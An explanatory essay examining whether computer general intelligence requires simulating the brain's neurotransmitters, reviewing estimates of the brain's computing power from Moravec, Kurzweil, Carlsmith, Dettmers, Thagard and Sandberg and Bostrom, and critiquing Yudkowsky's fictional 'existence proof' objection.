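# Does general intelligence in a computer require simulating the brain neurotransmitter by neurotransmitter?

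## How do forecasters estimate the computing power of the brain?

General intelligence is the ability to learn and perform well across the range of cognitive tasks that people can do. Because the human brain is the only undisputed example of it, forecasters have often predicted when computers will have the same ability by estimating how much computation the brain carries out and then asking when a computer will manage as much. The estimate depends on how closely the computer has to copy the brain. A program that only has to produce the brain's results might need fairly little computation, while one that followed every chemical signal from cell to cell would need an enormous amount. Anyone who suspects that only the chemical copy would be intelligent has to address the lower estimates, including where they come from and what they leave out.

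### Nerve cells and their signals

The brain contains roughly 100 billion nerve cells, or neurons (one count of adult male brains found 86 billion), and about as many other cells. A neuron has a cell body, branching extensions (dendrites) that receive most of its incoming signals, and one long fibre (the axon) that carries signals away. Pumps in the cell's membrane keep the concentrations of ions (charged atoms such as sodium and potassium) different inside and outside the cell. This produces a voltage across the membrane, typically around -70 millivolts at rest. Incoming signals raise or lower the voltage. If it reaches a threshold, at around -55 millivolts, channels in the membrane open, ions rush in, and the voltage jumps for about a thousandth of a second. This impulse, called a spike, travels down the axon to the branches at its far end, which meet other cells at synapses.

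At most synapses, a gap about 20 nanometres wide separates the axon's ending from the next cell, and a chemical called a neurotransmitter carries the signal across. When a spike arrives, it opens channels that let calcium into the axon's ending. The calcium can cause small sacs to merge with the membrane and release neurotransmitter into the gap. Whether this happens is partly a matter of chance, and the share of spikes that trigger a release ranges from less than 10% at some release sites to more than 90% at others. The neurotransmitter drifts across the gap and binds to receptors on the receiving cell. This opens ion channels, which move the cell's voltage slightly towards or away from its spike threshold. Neuroscientists summarise the expected size of that effect in a single number, the synaptic weight. Weights change with experience, and many researchers treat them as the main place where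 the brain stores what it has learned.

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) goes through this sequence, then asks how much of it a computer model would have to reproduce. He consulted more than 30 experts and wrote the report for Open Philanthropy (since renamed), a grant-making organisation that wanted to know when advanced AI might arrive. The report is the most thorough treatment of the question and collects most of the earlier attempts to answer it.

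### What FLOP/s measure

Carlsmith states his results in FLOP/s, or floating point operations per second. A floating point operation is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers in a format that computers use for both very large and very small quantities. Older estimates count computer instructions instead, usually in millions per second (MIPS). An instruction is a very basic step, such as adding two ten-digit numbers or storing the result in memory, as the roboticist Hans Moravec explains in *Rise of the Robots*. The estimates differ from one another by factors of ten and more, so the difference between the two units matters little.

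For scale, in 2020 a V100, a chip widely used for AI, performed about 10^14 FLOP/s and cost around $10,000. The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku performed about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, and its development cost about $1 billion. A computer also needs enough memory, and it must move data fast enough to keep its arithmetic units busy. Carlsmith assumes that memory and data transfer are adequate, so we can't tell from his figures which actual machine would match a brain.

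### Why compare computers with brains at all?

Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls working on computer vision in the early 1970s on a mainframe that was far too slow for real-time vision. His adviser John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, thought existing computers were already powerful enough and that only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. Moravec disagreed and tried to quantify the shortfall. He estimated that the brain performs about 10^12 switching operations per second, while the machines AI researchers had at the time performed 10^6.

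Forecasting AI is much easier if hardware is what holds it back, because the price of computing has fallen fairly regularly for decades and forecasters can extend that trend to estimate when computers will match the brain's computing power. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a dialogue with fictional versions of earlier forecasters, Yudkowsky (2021) objects that the date also depends on how fast people learn to design minds and how much computing they need at each stage of that knowledge, neither of which can be predicted by extending a trend. His objection applies to the predicted dates. It leaves open whether the estimate of the brain's computing power is sound, which can be examined separately.

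### Moravec's retina

By the mid-1980s Moravec wanted a firmer estimate than a count of switching operations could give, so he turned to the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The retina is part of the brain, and researchers understand it better than almost any other part. Its neurons, about 100 million of them, pass the image through several layers to about a million output cells, whose axons form the optic nerve. Each output cell responds to differences in light across space or over time in a small patch of the image. This lets it detect edges and movement, which robot vision programs also had to detect.

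That gave Moravec a rate of exchange between nerve tissue and computer instructions. In Moravec (1998), *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, a program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, and the retina processes about ten images per second. So:

1,000,000 output cells × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 10^9 instructions per second

Matching the retina therefore takes about a billion instructions per second. Moravec scaled this figure up to the whole brain, but sources disagree about his 1988 result. Yudkowsky has a fictional Moravec announce 10^13 operations per second that year, while Carlsmith attributes 10^14 to the real one. By Moravec's own account, he scaled by the number of neurons for *Mind Children* (1988) and got 10^13. For *Robot*, the later book, he scaled by volume, because neurons elsewhere in the brain tend to be much larger than those in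 the retina, and got 10^14. Yudkowsky therefore has the right figure for 1988. Carlsmith seems to have confused the two books, since a sentence about the brain's volume that he cites to 1988 appears in the 1998 chapter.

The tenfold difference between the books shows how much the estimates depend on the ratio used to scale up from the retina to the brain. The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, but Carlsmith estimates that it has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons and up to a million times as many synapses. We can't determine from the retina which ratio to use. The retina is also an unusual sample because it is highly specialised and probably changes less with experience than the rest of the brain. Merkle (1989) made a similar calculation in *Brain limits*, assuming that the retina performs the equivalent of 10^10 additions per second and that the brain is 100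 to 10,000 times larger, which gives 10^12 to 10^14 additions per second for the brain.

The billion itself may also be too low, because the retina does more than find edges and movement. It anticipates where a moving object is going, adjusts to an enormous range of light levels, and signals when an expected flash fails to appear. Carlsmith estimated the computation needed to run two neural-network models, published in 2017 and 2019, that predict the spikes of individual output cells from natural images. They need roughly 10^7 to 10^8 FLOP/s per cell, where Moravec had allowed a thousand instructions per second. Scaled up to the whole brain, that implies between 10^16 and 10^20 FLOP/s. Carlsmith gives these figures little weight, and he points out that predicting exactly when a cell will fire is a different task from finding an edge. This difference alone may explain much of the gap, because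 a program that imitates the cells has to do more than one that only performs their function.

Moravec's estimate of 10^14 instructions per second is for efficient programs that reproduce the combined effect of groups of about a thousand neurons. He did not mean it to cover a simulation of individual cells or the chemicals that pass between them. Spread over 100 billion neurons, the estimate comes to 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron. In the 1998 chapter, he concedes that this is probably too little to simulate an actual neuron, which can send out 1,000 finely timed pulses in a second.

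### Counting spikes

More commonly, forecasters count the brain's synapses, multiply by the number of spikes that reach each one per second, and allow a few operations per spike, without considering what any part of the brain is doing. In 1999, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil used this method, assuming 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, or 10^14 connections, and 200 calculations per second per connection, for a total of 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. In a 2005 book, he gave an upper figure of 10^19 for a simulation detailed enough to capture a particular personality, allowing 1,000 calculations per spike arriving at a synapse. The book also has estimates closer to Moravec's in method and size. One, based on a program that reproduces part of human hearing, is 10^14. Another, based on a simulated patch of the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain, is 10^15.

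Carlsmith lists nearly a dozen estimates by different people based on counting spikes, and they run from about 10^12 to 10^17. They differ mainly in the assumed numbers of synapses and spikes. They don't independently confirm one another, because they all rest on the assumption that spikes at synapses are the right thing to count and would all be wrong if it were false.

In his own version, Carlsmith justifies the assumption by arguing that what happens inside a cell can affect what the brain does only by changing the signals the cell sends to other cells. A model that gets those signals right can therefore leave out or summarise the rest. He then estimates three quantities.

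The number of synapses is uncertain, but most estimates fall between 10^14 and 10^15. Carlsmith estimates the rate of spikes mainly from the brain's energy use, because spikes use a lot of energy. One such calculation gives an average of 0.16 spikes per second for each neuron in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. An average of 1.8 per second for each neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Direct recordings tend to show higher rates, but they probably overrepresent the most active cells. Carlsmith settles on 0.1 to 1 spike per second, far below Kurzweil's estimate of 200.

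The last quantity is the number of FLOP for each spike that arrives, and it is the one that matters most for the neurotransmitter question. At the low end Carlsmith allows a single FLOP: add the synaptic weight to the receiving cell's voltage. That one addition stands in for the calcium, the sacs, the drifting molecules and the receptors. At the high end he allows 100 FLOP. This covers an engineer's estimate of 40 for the way the effect of a spike rises and fades over some 20 milliseconds, and leaves a margin for complications. The multiplication is then:

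10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 spike per second × 1 to 100 FLOP = 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s

A full estimate also includes the computation that determines when each neuron fires. For 10^11 neurons, Carlsmith allows between 100 and 1,000,000 FLOP/s each, depending on how detailed a model of the cell one thinks necessary, which again gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Learning, at up to 100 FLOP per spike, stays within the same range. He expects the brain's other chemical and electrical signals to add little, though the evidence for this is suggestive at best. Strictly, the components should be added together, but the inputs are so rough that he leaves the total at 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

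Carlsmith counts computation at a synapse only when a spike arrives, which lowers the total more than it may appear to. Many brain simulations instead update every synapse at every time step, whether or not anything has happened there. With a time step of one millisecond and one FLOP per update, the total starts at 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s, before any chemistry is included. Carlsmith regards the idle updates as an engineering inefficiency rather than something the brain's abilities depend on. This seems reasonable as long as the synapse's weight stays constant between spikes.

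### What Carlsmith concluded

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain does, and he puts the probability that more than 10^21 is required at under 10%. He bases the higher figure partly on the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information. Because of that minimum, a computer that ran on the brain's 20 watts and erased bits as ordinary chips do could perform at most about 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s, or about 10^21 if it used low-precision numbers. He does not regard this as a strict limit, since a brain could in principle compute while erasing very few bits, but several of the experts he consulted were confident that the human brain does not work that way.

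These probabilities leave a considerable chance that the answer lies between 10^15 and 10^21. They are also the judgement of one person, Carlsmith, who trained in philosophy and found no consensus among neuroscientists. He suspects that the experts who agreed to talk to him leaned towards low numbers.

He estimates how much computing power would be enough, given the right software, and doesn't claim that this is the minimum. The brain is one way of being intelligent, and a better design might need far less computing power. A sufficient amount still matters for the dispute over neurotransmitters, because if 10^15 FLOP/s really is enough for everything the brain can do, then a chemical simulation that needs many times more cannot be necessary. Anyone who thinks the chemical simulation is necessary must reject the estimate, and the natural objection is that a single addition cannot replace the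 chemistry of the synapse.

Later estimates fall both below and above Carlsmith's. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) uses Carlsmith's method but lowers the number of spikes arriving at synapses to between 10^13 and 10^14 per second and allows one FLOP for each. It then reduces the total by roughly another factor of 100, arguing that a programmer who understood the brain's methods could write them directly for silicon without simulating neurons. It concludes that 10^14 FLOP/s is more than enough, and that a single gaming computer of 2023 has a 75% chance of being able to run a system as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann at human speed. The essay does not justify the size of the final reduction, which is therefore better read as an informed guess than as a correction to Carlsmith. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the median of 108 predictions at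 the time was much higher, at 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, even though that question set a lower bar for intelligence.

### Running a system and training it

All of these figures are for running an intelligent system once it exists, and creating one takes additional computation. Present-day AI systems acquire their abilities through training, in which a computer repeatedly runs the system on examples and adjusts it a little each time. Carlsmith gives the example of an image-recognition network that uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify a picture and took about 10^19 FLOP to train, a billion times as much. A computer fast enough to run an intelligent system might therefore still be much too slow to train one in a reasonable time. Forecasters measure the computing power needed to run a system as a rate, in FLOP/s, and the computation needed to train it as a total, in FLOP.

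Moravec distinguished between training a system and running it in 1998. He expected large computers at the factory, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the one in the robot, to do the learning. The results could then be copied into any number of cheaper machines. Open Philanthropy wanted Carlsmith's estimate of the computing power needed to run the brain because the computing power needed for training depends in part on it. Training consists largely of running the system again and again, so an error in the estimate for running the brain carries over into the estimate for training. Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra used his estimates to work out when people could afford to train various kinds of systems.

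The amount of computation needed to train such a system is even less certain than the amount needed to run it. A person's first thirty years last roughly a billion seconds, so a brain equivalent to 10^15 FLOP/s would perform about 10^24 FLOP in that time. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* compares the ratio of training to running computation in brains with the ratio extrapolated from the language models of early 2023. The ratio for brains is about seven orders of magnitude lower, and the essay gives no good explanation for the difference.

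## What does the existence-proof argument say, and who has held something like it?

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky has a fictional character, Chris Humbali, object to estimates based on spikes. Humbali presents himself as a defender of intellectual humility. In a scene set in 1988, Yudkowsky's own counterpart, Eliezer, tells a fictional Moravec that someone who really understood minds could build one as capable as a human's with less computation than the brain uses. Humbali replies that the human brain is our only existence proof of general intelligence, the one actual case showing that it is possible. Perhaps, he says, a computer can have general intelligence only by simulating the brain "neurotransmitter-by-neurotransmitter", which would take many more operations per second than a count of spikes suggests. He asks how Eliezer can be confident that this isn't true.

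A "modern person" interrupts to ask whether this is a straw argument that nobody would have made, even in the past. Moravec and Eliezer shout back that people would have. Yudkowsky gives no example of anyone who did. Eliezer leaves most of the refutation to the reader because, he says, anyone who can't manage it won't follow the harder arguments later in the dialogue. He concedes that copying a particular person's mind into a computer might well require simulating the flow of neurotransmitters. But that would be whole brain emulation, a simulation accurate enough to behave as one particular brain would, and a computer could be generally intelligent without behaving like any particular person.

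### The argument step by step

Humbali speaks only a few sentences and leaves one step unstated. In full, the argument runs:

1. The human brain is the only known example of general intelligence.
2. We do not know which of the brain's physical processes its intelligence depends on.
3. So, for all we know, a computer can be generally intelligent only if it simulates the brain down to its neurotransmitters.
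4. Such a simulation takes far more computation than spike counting suggests.
5. So, for all we know, general intelligence in a computer takes far more computation than spike counting suggests.

Line 2 is unstated, but only it connects the one known example of general intelligence to brain chemistry. Line 4 is hard to dispute. In 2008, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute estimated that simulating the brain's individual molecules would take 10^43 FLOP/s. The main problem is the move from line 2 to line 3, which goes from not knowing how one design, the brain, works to a claim about every program that anyone could run.

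The phrase "neurotransmitter-by-neurotransmitter" is also vague. It could mean tracking every molecule, or only the amount of each chemical at each synapse. Eliezer takes Humbali to mean every molecule, and Humbali does not correct him. Tracking amounts would take much less computation. It is also more plausible that thinking depends on how much of a chemical reaches a synapse than on where each molecule goes.

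### Only possible, only findable, or merely not ruled out

Line 3 could express a belief that no program could be generally intelligent without simulating the brain's chemistry. A single counterexample would refute this, but proving it would mean ruling out every alternative design, and nobody has a theory of intelligence that does so. Carlsmith notes a similar imbalance throughout his work on the brain, where it is generally easier to show that a given amount of computation is enough than to show that it is necessary.

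Someone might instead accept that other designs exist but doubt that people could find them. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce the human brain. Engineers with no theory of intelligence might have to copy it, chemistry included, because they would not know what they could safely leave out. This position is more reasonable, but it rests on engineers' ignorance, so it weakens each time they produce one of the brain's abilities by other means. Even if the first success required copying everything, later ones might not, because researchers could remove details from a working simulation one at a time and see whether it still worked. The Future of Humanity Institute proposed using a very detailed model in much this way, as a standard for testing simpler ones.

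Humbali claims less than either of these, saying only that we can't rule out the need for a chemical simulation. A forecaster can hardly deny that, because very little about future AI is certain. But a possibility with no probability attached gives no reason to raise an estimate by any particular amount. Humbali still wants it to undermine Eliezer's confidence, and he treats every other unrefuted possibility as equally serious.

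The fictional Moravec asks Eliezer whether he would also dismiss a worry about long-term potentiation, the lasting strengthening of a synapse after repeated use. A neuron changes which proteins it makes to bring this about, and some people might worry that these changes add a good deal to the brain's computation. Moravec doubts it, because the changes take minutes or hours and stay inside the cell, while thousands of times as many spikes cross the brain in milliseconds. Eliezer also thinks it improbable, but considers it the kind of surprise that neuroscience sometimes produces. He finds it far less believable that every neurotransmitter molecule matters, though Humbali sees no difference between the two ideas.

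Several scientists and philosophers have argued that spike counts miss much of the brain's computation. People could easily mistake their views for Humbali's, but the implications differ. If a computationally demanding process inside neurons turned out to matter, forecasters would have to raise their estimates of how much the brain computes. That would not settle whether a computer needed to carry out the same process to be as capable.

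### Estimates that look inside the neuron

Most computer models of the mind treat a neuron as an electrical device that adds up its inputs and fires. In *How Molecules Matter to Mental Computation* (2002), the philosopher Paul Thagard argues that this leaves out much of the brain's computing. He describes the cell as a computer. Receptors on its surface take in molecules, proteins inside switch one another on and off, and the cell releases other molecules in response. Chemical signals also connect cells that have no synapse between them. A hormone can travel through the blood and affect a neuron a metre or more away, and some neurons release nitric oxide, a gas that spreads to many of their neighbours. Timing varies widely too. Some receptors open ion channels in under two milliseconds, others set off chemical reactions whose effects last for seconds, and small proteins called neuropeptides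 can act for hours or days.

Thagard admits there is little direct evidence linking problem solving to particular neurotransmitters. He connects the two through emotion, which depends heavily on brain chemistry and influences how people think. His best evidence comes from the neurologist Antonio Damasio, who studied patients with damage to the links between the neocortex and the amygdala, a region important for emotion. Their verbal and mathematical abilities were intact, but they made very poor decisions, apparently because they could no longer feel what mattered to them. This is good evidence that people need some way of judging what matters. It doesn't show that the judging has to be chemical, because the damage cut connections between regions rather than changing the chemistry of individual synapses.

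Thagard suggests that the brain's total computing power is 10^23 calculations per second, millions of times Kurzweil's figure of 2 × 10^16. He treats every protein in the brain as a small processor and supposes that one neuron can influence a million others through hormones. But he multiplies a billion proteins per neuron by 100 billion neurons and gets 10^17 instead of 10^20. Correcting this would raise his total to 10^26. He also multiplies processors by connections and calls the result calculations per second, without including a processing speed. He says that he does not know how to estimate the number of neurons that hormones reach, and that counting each protein as a processor may be wrong. His figure shows how much the total can grow when one counts proteins instead of spikes, but it does not measure anything the brain does.

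Thagard also does not claim that AI needs the chemistry. He compares models to maps, which need different amounts of detail for different purposes, and he wants molecular models to supplement the existing ones. He thinks engineers may build intelligent computers "by other means", as IBM did with its champion chess computer. But he doubts that such machines would have all of a person's mental capacities, and doubts even more that they would have anything like human consciousness.

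In one passage, Thagard comes close to the view that people could not find another way. Emotions direct our attention to the problems worth solving, and he thinks computers without them will struggle outside routine work. He suspects that the human emotional system may be too complicated for programmers to write, or for their programs to evolve. This is a claim about task performance, but it rests on a guess about how hard it would be to replace emotion with something simpler. Even his large figure of 10^23 would only have delayed AI, since he says Kurzweil expected computers to exceed it by 2060.

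In a 2015 blog post, the machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers arrived at a high figure by a different route. He was interested in dendrites, a neuron's receiving branches. A dendrite can produce a spike of its own when the voltage in one of its branches rises far enough, and this can strengthen the signals in neighbouring branches or help to make the whole cell fire. In 2013, new measurements had convinced Dettmers that these local spikes process information. He concluded that a single neuron resembles a small convolutional network, a type of AI system that recognises images by applying the same filters across the whole picture. His estimate for the whole brain is:

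86 billion neurons × 10,000 synapses × 200 steps per second × 250 dendrite branches × 25 for lingering effects = 1.075 × 10^21 FLOP/s

The last two factors account for most of the gap between this figure and the usual estimates, and both are doubtful. Multiplying synapses by branches implies a separate calculation for every pairing of the two, but each synapse sits on only one branch. A program could add up the inputs to each branch and then combine the branches, so the two amounts of work should be added, not multiplied. Dropping the factor of 250 for branches leaves about 4 × 10^18. The factor of 25 comes from counting five time steps at two stages of the calculation. A program that kept a running record of the cell's state and updated it at each step could avoid most of that extra computation too. That would leave about 1.7 × 10^17, only slightly above the top of Carlsmith's range.

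Dettmers regards 10^21 as a lower bound because he left out protein signals, changes in gene activity, the brain's non-neuronal cells and much else, though he gives hardly any estimates of what these would add. He insists that neurotransmitters are a neuron's true output, and that people mistake spikes for it because spikes are easier to measure. But his model does not follow neurotransmitters in any detail. It multiplies the amount released by the number of receptors, which is close to the usual practice of summarising a synapse as a single weight. The best-known argument for a figure of 10^21 therefore depends on dendrites rather than on detailed synaptic chemistry.

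Dettmers goes further than Thagard about what AI needs. He calls it naïve to expect general intelligence from much less computation than the brain performs, because he thinks evolution has thoroughly tuned the brain to make the most of limited calories. But he accepts that engineers need not copy every detail of the brain, and says the real question is how much they must copy. His conclusion about the amount of computation is therefore similar to Humbali's, but he doesn't claim that a computer must simulate the brain's chemistry.

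Since then his argument has moved further from biology. About five years after the post, Dettmers wrote that general intelligence was physically impossible on ordinary computers, mainly because of limits on heat, component size and signal speed. He defined it as requiring that a system not make silly mistakes that a competent person would avoid. If it only had to solve problems better than people on average, he would largely have accepted a colleague's forecast of when it would arrive. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, an essay from December 2025, he again argues from hardware, claiming that AI chips have almost stopped improving and that steady progress takes exponentially growing resources. He also requires a general intelligence to do physical work, which adds the difficulties of robotics. If he is right about any of this, the obstacle is computing hardware or robotics, not the chemistry of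 synapses.

The best-known advocate of biologically detailed simulation is Henry Markram, a neuroscientist who launched the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland in 2005 and later a much larger European project. He mainly wanted to understand how the brain works and what goes wrong in disease. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* makes a similar case for emulating whole brains: researchers could alter an emulation as easily as any computer model, while keeping the realism of a biological system. The essay acknowledges other ways to study disease and consciousness. A scientist who wants to know what dopamine does needs a model that includes dopamine, but may have no view on whether a machine needs dopamine to be intelligent. Despite his own high estimate, Dettmers considers brain simulations poor evidence about AI. They can reproduce patterns of activity found in real brains, but he would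 want to see one recognise objects, or do something else useful, before drawing conclusions from it.

### Would a detailed simulation be enough?

Humbali assumes that a sufficiently detailed simulation would be intelligent. Some of the writers who most emphasize the brain's biology deny this, but several of them are talking about consciousness or understanding. A computer might lack those and still do everything a person can do.

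The philosopher John Searle argues that a program only manipulates symbols according to their form, and that this can never be sufficient for a mind, because thoughts have meaning. In his Chinese Room example, a person who knows no Chinese follows written instructions for answering questions in Chinese. The answers are perfectly good, but the person understands none of them. Searle assumes that the program performs well and disputes only that it understands. In 1980 he considered a program that simulated the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain, and concluded that it would not understand Chinese either. His argument therefore doesn't support higher estimates of the computation that AI requires. If he is right, a machine could match people at every task without understanding anything, so forecasts of what machines will be able to do would not change.

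*The Biological Prerequisite for Artificial General Intelligence* (Atilgan, 2025) blurs this distinction. Atilgan says general intelligence can be achieved only by connecting computers to living nerve tissue in both directions, or by rebuilding the human nervous system "at biological fidelity", with some 600 trillion synapses and dozens of types of neurotransmitter. His position resembles Humbali's, except that he rejects simulation altogether. He wants a physical system that reproduces the brain's electrochemical processes, and says that a simulated neuron is no more a neuron than simulated water is wet. Because he defines intelligence by the process and not the output, he says that a machine whose behaviour nobody could tell apart from a thinking person's would still not be generally intelligent. That definition means no achievement by a computer could count as evidence against his view.

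Atilgan, who is at the University of the West of Scotland, published the paper on his own website, and it reports no experiments. His two routes, which he calls logically exhaustive, are exhaustive only if intelligence requires biology, which is what he set out to prove. His discussion of consciousness has a similar weakness, since he says there is no evidence that digital computation produces experience and elsewhere concludes that it cannot. His claim most relevant to task performance is that people need hunger, fatigue and emotion to decide which problems matter and how urgent they are. Thagard made much the same point about emotion, with evidence from patients. Neither shows that a program couldn't set priorities in some other way.

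The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose does make a claim about performance. In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), he argued that mathematicians can recognise the truth of statements that a given set of formal rules cannot prove, and that their understanding must therefore go beyond anything a computer can do. He and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff later proposed that the brain does this through quantum events in microtubules, tiny protein tubes that help cells keep their shape. If they are right, no program on an ordinary computer would be enough, even one that simulated every neurotransmitter. Critics usually reply that Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which Penrose relies on, applies only to consistent sets of rules, and that mathematicians cannot be sure their own reasoning is consistent.

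Theories about quantum events in neurons have also led to some very large estimates of the brain's computing power. According to the blogger Nader Elhefnawy (2022), the physicist Jack Tuszynski and his colleagues suggested a figure equivalent to about 10^28 calculations per second, roughly a trillion times Kurzweil's. Elhefnawy adds that these theories are extremely controversial and have no empirical support so far. The figure is also hard to reconcile with Penrose's argument, because it implies that enough calculations could simulate the brain, and Penrose thinks that no number would be enough.

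Kirkpatrick (2025), a mathematician at the University of Illinois, makes the related argument that devices would need a new kind of computing to replicate people. *Minding the gap between artificial and human computers* has better academic standing than Atilgan's article because a neuroscience journal accepted it, though as a hypothesis article, a format for proposing ideas. One reason Kirkpatrick gives is that mathematicians prove theorems that lie outside the logic of artificial computers. A stronger formal system can indeed prove theorems that a weaker one cannot. For example, Goodstein's theorem, a statement about sequences of whole numbers, can be proved in set theory but not from the standard axioms of arithmetic. But a computer can use the axioms of set theory too, so such examples do not separate people from machines.

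Kirkpatrick's other reason is that neurons do more than transistors, the switches in a computer chip. This is true, but forecasters already allow for it. A chip needs many transistors to perform one FLOP, and Carlsmith's upper figure amounts to a million FLOP per second for each neuron.

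## How much computation would a neurotransmitter-level simulation need?

Humbali never says how much computation his chemical simulation would need. That depends mostly on whether the program has to track every molecule in the brain, only the neurotransmitter molecules, or just the amount of neurotransmitter at each synapse.

### The cost of each level of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, give the figures that most later writers use. Their report for the Future of Humanity Institute grew out of a workshop in Oxford in 2007, at which John Fiala, one of the participants, proposed a scale of levels of detail. For each level they multiply the number of items that a simulation tracks by the FLOP needed to update one item and by the number of updates per second. Eight of their eleven levels have a result:

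| Level | What the simulation tracks | Items | Updates per second | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Cell populations | Average activity of groups of neurons, and the connections between groups | 10^13 connections | 10^2 | 10^15 |
| 4. Spiking network | The firing of each neuron and the changing state of each synapse | 10^15 connections | 10^3 | 10^18 |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Voltages, currents, ion channels and ion concentrations in small compartments of each cell | 10^15 compartments | 10^4 | 10^22 |
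| 6. Metabolome | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and of metabolites, the small molecules of a cell's chemistry | 10^18 concentrations | 10^4 | 10^25 |
| 7. Proteome | Concentrations of proteins, and the activity of genes | 10^19 concentrations | 10^4 | 10^26 |
| 8. Protein complexes | How proteins have joined together | 10^20 states | 10^4 | 10^27 |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | Where in the cell these complexes are | 10^21 states | 10^6 | 10^30 |
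| 10. Single molecules | The position and random behaviour of every molecule | 10^25 molecules | 10^15 | 10^43 |

From level 4 down, each level includes the details of the level above and adds its own. Sandberg and Bostrom put question marks next to the quantum level at the bottom and the two most abstract levels, which describe whole brain regions or functional modules.

They call their inputs order-of-magnitude guesses and "quite debatable". Some of their arithmetic is also loose. Carlsmith points out in his notes for Open Philanthropy that they allow 10 FLOP per update at level 4, which makes the product 10^19, not 10^18. Level 5 comes to 10^22 only if one counts compartments and ignores the ten variables in each. Neither error matters much, because the table spans 28 orders of magnitude.

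Simulating the brain at a finer scale takes more computation because smaller things are more numerous and change faster, so a program must update more of them more often. Between the metabolome and single molecules, the required computation rises by 18 orders of magnitude, although each update is still assumed to take 1,000 FLOP. The shorter time step accounts for eleven of the 18, and the larger number of items for the other seven. At level 10, each step lasts 10^-15 seconds, short enough to follow the vibration of atoms inside a molecule.

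Memory requirements also grow, though less steeply. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate 8,000 terabytes for a spiking network, a million for the metabolome and 3 × 10^14 for individual molecules. According to Carlsmith, the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich lacked even the 10,000 terabytes he needed to store the synaptic weights for a large brain simulation, so his program had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step.

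A more abstract simulation takes less computation, but the modeller has to understand more about how the brain works. Basic mechanics is enough to describe how a molecule moves, but a program that represents a brain region as a single unit has to contain a correct theory of what the region does.

Markram, the founder of the Blue Brain Project, estimated in a 2018 video cited by Carlsmith that a real-time molecular simulation of the human brain would need about 4 × 10^29 FLOP/s. That is close to Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for level 9 and more than ten trillion times lower than their figure for level 10, so "molecular simulation" can evidently mean very different things. Markram does not think that every useful model needs that much computation. In 2012 a journalist reported that his estimate for a very detailed simulation of the whole brain was 10^18.

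### Which level did the workshop expect to need?

The table lists the computation needed at each level of detail, but it doesn't show which level a working emulation would require. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that somewhere between atoms and whole brain regions there is a level below which the details stop mattering. They call this scale separation. Computers have it, so one can imitate an old machine bit by bit without modelling the electric currents in its circuits. Turbulent fluids lack it because their smallest movements affect their largest ones. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that the separation in the brain might occur at the synapse, where a simple model of the effect on the next cell could replace the chemistry, or a little lower, where concentrations could replace individual molecules. An emulation would need to model individual neurotransmitter molecules only if both suggestions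 were wrong.

Sandberg and Bostrom report an informal poll of the workshop's participants. The consensus was for levels 4 to 6, from spiking networks to the metabolome, which would need 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s. Neurotransmitters enter the scale at level 6, as concentrations, so only the top of that range includes them. Two people were more optimistic about abstract models. Two others thought an emulation might need elements of level 8 or 9, at least at first, though most of a mature one could run at level 4 or 5. Nobody is recorded as choosing level 10. Fiala thought level 4 was the minimum for capturing what is specific to an individual brain, but that level 6 or deeper was probably necessary to capture everything ion channels, proteins and chance contribute to the brain's computation.

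This is weak evidence about AI. Sandberg and Bostrom thank only 13 participants by name, including philosophers and an economist, and Carlsmith suspects strong selection effects in who attended. The participants were also judging whole brain emulation, not general intelligence, and they had no method for finding the right level of detail. Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who took part, makes this last criticism in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's interview *Randal A Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* (2014). He says those involved largely agree that the report was not really a roadmap. It concentrates on scanning the brain's structure and does not deal explicitly with system identification, the problem of working out how an unknown system behaves, which Koene considers fundamental to any question about levels of detail.

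### How a program follows molecules across a synapse

Software that tracks neurotransmitter molecules one by one already exists. MCell, short for Monte Carlo cell, simulates the movements and reactions of molecules inside and between cells. Monte Carlo methods use random numbers to imitate random processes. The user supplies a three-dimensional model of the membranes around a synapse, with receptors on the receiving side. When a vesicle, one of the sacs that hold neurotransmitter, releases its contents, the program places the molecules at the release point and moves each one a random distance in a random direction. Molecules bounce off membranes and may bind to free receptors they meet, with a probability that depends on the known rate of the reaction. The program repeats the movements and reactions at each time step.

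Dittrich (2014), in *Overview of MCell Methods*, explains how the program picks the distance. It draws a random number X between 0 and 1 and finds the R for which

X = erf(R) − (2/√π) × R × e^(−R²)

Here erf is the error function, a standard function related to the bell curve. R is the distance in units of √(4Dt), where t is the length of the time step and D, the diffusion coefficient, measures how quickly the substance spreads. The average distance is about 1.13 of these units. Real neurotransmitter molecules move because water molecules keep hitting them. The formula already includes the combined effect of these collisions, so the program doesn't have to simulate the water, which saves an enormous amount of computation.

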